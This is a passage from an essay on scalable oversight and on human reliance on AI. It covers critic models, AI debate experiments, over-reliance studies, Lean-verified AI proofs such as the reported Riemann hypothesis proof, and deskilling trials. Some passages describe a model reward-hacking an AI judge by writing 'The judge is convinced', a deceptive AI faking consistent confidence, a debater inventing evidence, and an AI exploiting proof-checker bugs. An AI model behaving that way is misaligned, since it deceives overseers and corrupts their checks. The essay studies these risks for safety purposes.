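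*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to computer code and compared human reviewers with an AI critic working alone. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them as an answer key. Other contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language, spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

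In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors without it, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though more than people working alone. They often deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

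McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second reviewers downgraded "flawless" answers by that much only 6 percent of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have agreed because the critique was persuasive, and these answers had no planted bugs that could be used to check the reviewers' judgments.

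McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones, which would make the reviewers' errors less independent.

### Debate between two AIs

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The AI debaters had read the stories and argued for three rounds. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

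Judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with the single adviser and 88 percent after a debate. Someone who always believed the adviser would have scored 50 percent, so the judges with an adviser were using some judgment of their own. Deferring is harder in a debate because the two sides disagree. Judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. In the version where they only read the debate, they gave 65 percent of their verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those were correct. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

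Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were, in experiments with AI judges. The judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was more persuasive. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had found a similar contrast when it compared AI debaters with more skilled human ones. This is probably the best argument for debate, since AI systems are likely to become more persuasive whether or not they become more honest.

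Much of the success depended on a program that marked which quotations matched the story, so judges knew which ones were genuine. Without it, Khan and colleagues note, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story and the judge would have had no way to find out. GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind the debaters, scored about 93 percent when it could read the story and answer the question directly, more than people achieved by judging its debates. Debate is meant for situations in which people can't count on the AI to answer honestly, but they may not have a trustworthy quotation checker then either.

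### Debates about contested facts

Later experiments used questions on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent after a debate, but fell from 61 to 60 percent after a conversation with a single adviser that was wrong about half the time.

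When the adviser contradicted people, 75 percent of those who had been wrong switched to the right answer, but 51 percent of those who had been right gave it up. People could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to benefit overall. Their probability estimates were also less accurate after talking to the adviser than after debates. The Brier score, where higher is worse, was 0.335 with the adviser and 0.231 with debates. The adviser's score was worse than people would have got by always answering 50 percent.

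*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of experiments with 507 people and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten subjects in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent with debate and fell from 51 to 49 percent with a single adviser, though this fall could easily be due to chance.

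Only the last 8 points of the 16-point improvement are clearly better than guessing. There were two possible answers, so people who scored 41 percent would have risen to 50 if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. The group with the single adviser started at chance, so guessing would not have raised its score. Still, the result is in the same direction as the two earlier ones, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, which makes the task more like a real dispute between experts.

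Combining people's verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debates to 65 percent afterward. Discussion among the judges didn't help: accuracy was 63 percent before it and 62 percent after. One would expect this if the judges' mistakes were partly independent, because a vote can cancel such mistakes without anyone being persuaded.

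Replacing the human judges with AI gave mixed results. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop may have been chance. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a small example of what can happen when an AI judge controls training. A model with no opponent learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

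Human judges can be swayed by style too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative tactics, such as needless jargon, moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Over-reliance and what people see

Over-reliance means following an AI when it is wrong and so doing worse than one would have alone. It isn't always careless, because checking takes effort and someone who knows that an AI is usually right may reasonably decide not to check. But a reviewer who makes that choice every time adds nothing to the review. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that this could happen if reviewers are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation.

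Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), another team at the company, tested which kinds of help have this effect in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and were right 75.1 percent of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the team measured its confidence by how often its usable verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where this measure was 62 percent or less, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 89.3 percent accuracy, better than either alone.

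Jain and colleagues then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's work on these difficult sentences. The table compares their accuracy with that of people who had no help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
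| Verdict and confidence level | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quoted evidence clearly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, at about 86 percent, but they lost this advantage when the AI was wrong. Showing a confidence level did not prevent over-reliance, even though the level was never above about 62 percent for these sentences. People who saw the opposing cases were about as accurate as people working alone, perhaps because they ignored the cases. This result is less favorable to debate than the others, but each side presented its case only once and could not reply.

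*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with a chatbot's answers to questions. When the chatbot was wrong, people were right 31.8 percent of the time if they saw only its answer and sources, 21.8 percent if they saw the answer alone, and 17.2 percent if the answer came with an explanation. When the chatbot was right, sources helped less than an explanation did, so making people do the checking has some drawback. Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice, which reduced over-reliance in experiments cited by Jain and colleagues. One of Bowman's participants also found that asking for separate facts first made false answers less tempting.

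The combined system reached 91.3 percent when the people judging the difficult sentences saw quoted evidence. Some of the improvement over 89.3 percent may have come from practice, because these people took part later and many had done the task before. In a further round, people without help averaged 82.7 percent on the full set, up from 75.1 percent. Evidence no longer helped them, and the full display with a verdict and confidence level made them less accurate than they were alone. An assistant that helps novices can therefore make people who are good at the task less accurate, which matters for alignment researchers because they are not novices.

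The combined system worked because a fixed rule decided when to use the human vote, so nobody had to judge case by case how far to trust the AI. People in the forecasting experiments made that judgment badly. But the rule depends on the AI's confidence reflecting its accuracy. A deceptive AI could appear confident by giving the same false verdict every time, and no person would see that case.

### The need for a known answer

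Experimenters can tell good judgment from deference in these studies only because they know the answers. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. In alignment, by contrast, experts who have read everything relevant to an open question still disagree about it.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, breaking such a question into parts would still be useful if people could judge each part more easily than the whole, but it is not known whether this is true of alignment research.

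Researchers could partly get around the missing answer key by planting errors. They could insert a flaw into a safety argument that seems sound and see whether reviewers with AI help find it more often than reviewers without. This is worth trying, and I expect AI help to show some benefit, given how well critiques worked on summaries and code. But someone has to understand a flaw to plant it. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were quite different from the ones AI systems produce naturally, and the most dangerous errors in a safety argument may be ones nobody yet knows how to insert.

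## Case reports from mathematics and theoretical physics

In the experiments on checking AI work, somebody always knew the right answer. Mathematicians now accept some results that nobody knew beforehand, and whose proofs nobody has followed in full, because a computer program has checked every step. Some of these results came from a person working with an AI, so they are evidence on whether such a pair can solve open problems.

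### How a proof checker works

Most of the recent results use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel, which does the checking, accepts a step only if one of a fixed set of rules allows it, however plausible the step is and whoever wrote it. For example, if a file already contains proofs of A and of "A implies B", the kernel accepts B. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, so they don't have to start from the axioms.

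People who want to rely on a formal proof don't have to read the proof, but they still need to know that the statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of a statement that doesn't. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

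An expert can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest definitions, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was Axiom's proof of it. In other cases the code proves less than the paper does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard found that of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

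The kernel could also be faulty. Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and an AI trained to pass the check might find another. Mathematicians guard against this by running the same proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug.

Carlsmith worried that people may have no reason to trust the process that produces AI research. With these precautions, they can accept a formal proof of a well-understood statement without trusting that process, because a deceptive system would have to produce a false proof that every checker accepts.

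### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that, apart from some well-known exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on the vertical line of complex numbers with real part 1/2. The location of these points governs how regularly the prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on November 20, 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for a larger family of functions.

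*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work at length. According to that account, Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to imitate an argument by Stepanov that settles a similar problem about objects that are easier to handle. Stepanov's argument uses functions that vanish several times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge had a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem.

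From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example involves theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The work in the simplified setting had led the two of them to consider linking many theta lifts in a chain. Claude proposed that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about 1,000 for numbers up to a million.

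The timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced an argument related to Stepanov's, to November 16. So one of the starting points came from a competitor's release, and Alpöge recognized how it could be used.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. Find an upper limit for certain weighted sums over prime numbers, valid throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000.
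2. Show that a zero to the right of the vertical line would conflict with that limit, so there are none.
3. Use the symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left as well.

The first step, which includes the chain of theta lifts, is the difficult one. Alpöge has little mastery of some of the theory this step uses, and he released the result before he had learned much of the surrounding mathematics.

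The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code. But the statement being proved is just two lines long and was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several checkers had accepted every step. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

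Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, both used Claude Code to run their checks. The circularity is limited because the agent ran existing checkers and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the work. One independently written kernel checked the whole proof in 28 minutes on a large computer. If Claude Code had misreported a result, someone else's run would have exposed it.

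On November 25, Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with the same theorem statements in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. Much of the original length evidently came from how Claude had written the proof, which fits Alpöge's expectation that people would find far simpler arguments.

### Who did what in other cases

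The Riemann proof falls between projects in which people did most of the thinking and results that AI produced largely by itself. The Equational Theories Project, which UCLA mathematician Terence Tao started in 2024, was of the first kind. Its goal was to determine, for every ordered pair of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, whether the first law implies the second, a total of 22,028,942 questions. For example, x·y = y·x does not imply (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). Volunteers and conventional theorem-proving programs divided up the work, and language models played only a small part. Lean checked all the answers, so strangers could contribute without having to be trusted.

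Earlier in 2026, an unreleased Claude model had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. In the process, Anthropic says, the model unintentionally found a better bound for a related question about the zeros, and the mathematicians Alpöge and Ralph Furman then studied the work to understand it. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the improvement as 41.6 to 67.2 percent and reports that Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The proof that Alpöge guided came later the same year. His guidance may explain the later success, but the AI may also have improved in between.

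In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed decades earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Human contribution is even less visible in OpenAI's results of November 24 on linear programming, a method for finding the best choice under many constraints. One result concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Hirsch asked whether the number of steps needed to go from one corner to another along the edges is always at most the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has 6 sides and 3 dimensions, and going between opposite corners takes 3 steps. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, and attention then shifted to the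 polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial formula limits the number of steps. Specialists disagreed about whether it was true, and OpenAI's model proved that there is no such formula. OpenAI also released an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the data have.

Huiberts writes that the results felt inevitable but still mark "the end of an era". Kalai (2026) notes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that AI has produced many results on questions he posed or studied. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered the work.

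| Case | Who chose the question | Who found the main idea | What checked it | Who understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equational Theories Project | Tao | Volunteers and conventional programs | Lean | Volunteers, for the proofs they wrote |
| Bound on zeros of the zeta function | People asked about the hypothesis, and the model answered something else | Claude | Lean, Alpöge and Furman | Alpöge and Furman studied it afterward |
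| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, then Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then largely Claude | Lean and several independent checkers | Nobody completely, as of late November |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Researchers in optimization | OpenAI's model, with undisclosed guidance | Lean | Specialists have only begun to study it |

Translating known proofs into Lean offers examples of both automation and amplification. People needed about 20 years of combined labor to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. In September 2026, an Anthropic model took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard had been working on himself. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he points out that the model used a proof from 1995 instead of the modern one he had chosen, so the result was not quite what he had set out to make. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell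 Taylor describes a more collaborative use. He has AI translate his own papers into Lean and uses the result to improve his research. He already understands the argument and uses the checker to find out whether it holds.

### Certified but not yet understood

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that the word "proof" covers two things. A logical proof establishes that a statement is true, and a machine can check it. An intelligible proof lets mathematicians see why the statement is true, explain this to one another and use the ideas elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. With AI, a logical proof can now exist without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede were responding to OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, which they describe as an answer but not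 yet a solution.

They don't think understanding is enough by itself either. An argument can convey a major insight without establishing its conclusion, and they cite the complaint that William Thurston's incompletely proved geometrization theorem became an obstacle for others. Much of alignment research currently consists of appealing arguments that nobody can verify.

Some AI-assisted proofs are easier to understand than others. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results announced on the same day by how well people had "digested" them. The best digested was a proof about the Euler equations for fluids, which a person can read. The Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy is clear but it still needs a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof came last. Alpöge worked on all three with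 AI, so the same researcher can end up understanding some AI-assisted proofs much better than others.

Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The November 22 version reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, but proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. This is a useful kind of amplification, because a number theorist is using AI to understand something that AI produced. But a reader still couldn't follow the whole proof from the guide.

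A readable paper that accompanies a formal proof may not explain it. Torres cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Lean's check therefore does not show whether the written argument is correct, and someone who learned that argument would not know why Lean accepted the theorem.

Sometimes it is enough to know that a proof is correct. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now rely on those conclusions without understanding the proof. But they also valued the problem for the new mathematics they expected a solution to require. A few days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to that problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues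 (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome AI but fear that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage. These are still predictions. The first simplification of the Riemann proof arrived within five days, and it is too early to know whether people will come to understand the proof's ideas.

### When the answer key is wrong

Theoretical physics has no equivalent of Lean, but many of its calculations have a definite answer, so people can compare an AI's answers with those of experts. The experts can also be wrong. Suppose an AI gets 49 of 50 research calculations right, and the experts got five of those 49 wrong. Graded against the experts' answers, the AI would score only 44.

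If developers trained the AI on that answer key, they would penalize it for being right and teach it the experts' mistakes. Experimenters who used the key to test human reviewers would also mark them wrong for accepting the AI's correct answers.

Such disagreements could also improve what people know in fields that have no proof checker. Once physicists trace a disagreement to a particular calculation, they can recheck it and see who made the error, which they may never have looked for otherwise. But the problem needs to be well defined, because a disagreement is much harder to settle when experts don't agree on what would count as a right answer.

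### What the successes leave out

Nobody knows how often attempts like Alpöge's fail. If a company solves 5 famous problems, the public hears about 5 successes whether the company tried 50 problems or 5,000. Mathematicians who spent months on an AI's plausible but useless suggestions have little reason to write about it.

The cases also lack a comparison group. To measure what Alpöge added, we would need to know how Claude would have done without him, or with a less expert partner. Torres reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. This suggests that experts still matter for the hardest problems, but both the problems and the models differed. The same model might also have found a proof from a single prompt a few months later.

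The division of credit is based largely on the recollection of Alpöge, who works for the company whose AI he praises, and Claude compiled the timeline. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI had helped them on tasks of about two hours, so an account of several weeks' work deserves at least as much caution.

Claims that AI has solved a problem can be wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had not known about. The literature search was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

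### From proofs to alignment

In the Riemann case, a person and an AI settled a question that generations of mathematicians could not, and that the AI had not settled when it tried before. This is evidence against the view that AI-assisted people can only do familiar work faster. But the person's share of the work seems to be shrinking. Alpöge provided a direction and recognized promising ideas, which is close to Ashby's amplification of selection, while most of the released results needed hardly any human selection once someone had chosen the problem.

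Mathematics can tolerate this because it has a nearly perfect way to check proofs, so a mathematician can be certain of a theorem without contributing anything to its proof. An alignment researcher in the same position would have to trust the AI, except where the question can be put in a form that a program can check.

Researchers could try to put more of alignment into that form, but they would have trouble stating what to prove. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but nobody has an agreed formal definition of an honest AI system. A definition that overlooks one kind of deception would be like a version of Fermat's theorem that doesn't exclude zero. No proof of that version will pass, because it is false, but a faulty definition of honesty might be easy to satisfy, and then the proof would pass and the system could still deceive people. A theorem also depends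 on assumptions about the system it describes, and Lean can't check whether a real AI meets them.

Skill at proving theorems also doesn't guarantee good judgment about questions without a checker. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, asked to forecast whether someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, put the probability at 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters also did poorly, with the Metaculus estimate at around 2035 just before the announcement. One missed forecast is weak evidence about calibration, but planning alignment research involves predicting what AI will be able to do next year.

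One case also gives a weak reason to worry that teams using similar AI models will make the same errors. *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Verdugo, 2026) proves a theorem about choosing the best items from a sequence when each must be accepted or rejected on arrival. The proof came from a conversation with ChatGPT. Before uploading the paper, Verdugo discovered that another team had posted the same result a day earlier, with an essentially identical approach. This would be unsurprising if both teams were using similar models. Duplicating a correct proof only wastes some effort, but two alignment teams that got the same wrong argument from the same model might take their agreement as confirmation.

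The closest parallel to reviewing a safety argument may be the review of a proof that nobody had written in Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres recounts that another expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had written to him about problems they had found using different AI models. Masullo himself said the draft was far from ready, so problems were easier to find in it than in a finished paper. Still, people using AI found problems in a long informal argument within a day and could then show the author where to look.

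## Experiments that take the AI away

Alpöge, Buzzard and Tao learned mathematics before AI systems could do research in it. When Alpöge saw that one of Claude's ideas was worth pursuing, he used judgment he had developed mostly without AI. Younger researchers will do much of their learning with AI, and experienced ones already do much of their daily work with it. So it matters whether people who use AI still develop this judgment, and whether those who already have it keep it.

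Experimenters have some people work with AI and others without it, usually assigned at random, and then test everyone without AI. The first phase measures how much AI improves performance while people are using it, and the second measures the ability they retain without it.

### Never learned, forgotten, or given up

If the AI users do worse in the second phase, they may have missed something that the others learned by practicing, they may have lost a skill they used to have, or they may still have the skill but give up more quickly.

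Suppose two groups both score 60 percent on a first test, and a month later the group without AI scores 75. If the AI users score 60 again, they have probably missed out on learning, and if they score 50, they have lost some ability. But they would also score 60 if they left a fifth of the questions blank and got 75 percent of the rest right. In that case, they have learned as much as the other group but given up on some questions. To tell these cases apart, an experiment needs a test beforehand and a record of which questions people skipped.

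Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for using notes, a calculator or another aid to reduce mental work. Offloading can lead to any of the three results. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill through long disuse. Each act of delegation may be reasonable, even though together they wear the skill away. The paper considers deskilling relatively easy to detect, because people do worse on tests they used to pass, and in principle easy to treat, because they can start practicing again. Alignment researchers don't take regular tests of how well they judge arguments, so their judgment could decline without anyone noticing.

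### Giving up after ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized online trials with 1,222 people in the United States. Two tested fraction arithmetic and one tested reading comprehension. People in the AI group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 had each fraction problem and its solution in advance, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct answer. After 10 to 15 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

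The AI group did better while it had the AI. The table gives the results on the last three problems, for the 1,058 people left after exclusions. The effect size is the difference in correct answers, measured in standard deviations.

| Trial | People | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Effect size | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
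| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a test given beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that trial was small enough to be due to chance, although it was clear in the reading trial.

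Giving up explains only part of the lower scores. In the second trial, people who had used AI correctly answered about 79 percent of the problems they attempted, compared with 83 percent for people who hadn't, so about 4 points of the 6-point gap remain. This is a rough calculation, because the people who skipped a problem may have been the ones who would have got it wrong. Much of the remaining gap could be due to missed practice. People without AI had just worked through eleven problems by themselves, and people get better at fractions with practice.

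In the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They got 65 percent of the final problems right, while people who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 percent, about the same as the comparison group. They also skipped 13 percent of the problems, against 5 percent for the people who had asked for hints. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless. Those who had the AI available and ignored it scored 89 percent, well above the comparison group, which had no AI. Ignoring the AI would not have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the easy test beforehand had found no clear difference.

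*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same difficulty, because each person decided whether to ask for AI help, although the experimenters randomly varied what it cost. People who had asked for help later solved 3.42 logic puzzles a minute alone, against 3.86 for people who had not. The study does show that the AI users' performance with help overstated how well they would do without it, which anyone who hires or promotes researchers might keep in mind.

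Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the trials did not test them. The trials also don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, because participants did the final problems right after losing access to the AI.

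### A tutor that withholds the answer

The best evidence that the form of help matters comes from a school, because there the experimenters assigned it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced, and then they took an exam without any aids. The experiment randomly determined which of three kinds of practice a student had:

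- One group had only textbooks and notes.
- Another also had a plain tutor, GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window.
- The last group had a guarded tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

During practice, students with only books scored about 28 out of 100, those with the plain tutor about 42, and those with the guarded tutor about 64. On the exam, the scores were about 32, 27 and 32. The plain tutor raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The guarded tutor avoided this drop, but its students did no better on the exam than those with only books, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice.

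The plain tutor was also wrong about half the time, but when Bastani and colleagues compared topics, they found no clear sign that its errors of logic had lowered exam scores. They think students used the tutor as a crutch, and the most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?"

Students with the plain tutor did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had. The programmers in METR's first trial made a similar mistake about their speed.

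People can also learn from AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a mathematics experiment with 274 people, those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, while those who got no help improved by about 2 percent. This is a weaker test than the experiment in Turkey, where students without AI had their books and notes.

A guarded tutor needs someone who already knows the answer and the usual mistakes. Nobody knows these for an open question in alignment. An assistant could still withhold its own opinion, but its hints might lead people to a wrong conclusion.

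### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a study done at Anthropic with 52 adults who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs that required Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs correctly on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

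The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 members had run out of time on the second program. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

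Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
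| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, slightly more than the people without AI. They took about 23 minutes, against 24 for the twelve in the top three rows, so on average learning more took no extra time. Only those who had the AI write everything were clearly faster. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own style. Someone with a better grasp of programming may ask better questions and also do better on a quiz. A trial that randomly assigned people a style would settle this, but Shen and Tamkin did not run one.

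They expect a greater loss with agents, since a person who hands over a whole task doesn't even have to think about what to ask. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the trial that a quiz taken minutes later may not predict what people know in the long run.

None of these trials shows people losing a skill they already had. The students and programmers failed to learn something new, and much of the effect on Liu's participants may have come from missed practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also argues that such results do not establish a durable loss of skill.

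### Doctors who may have lost a skill

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After its introduction, doctors used the AI on some days and worked without it on others. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

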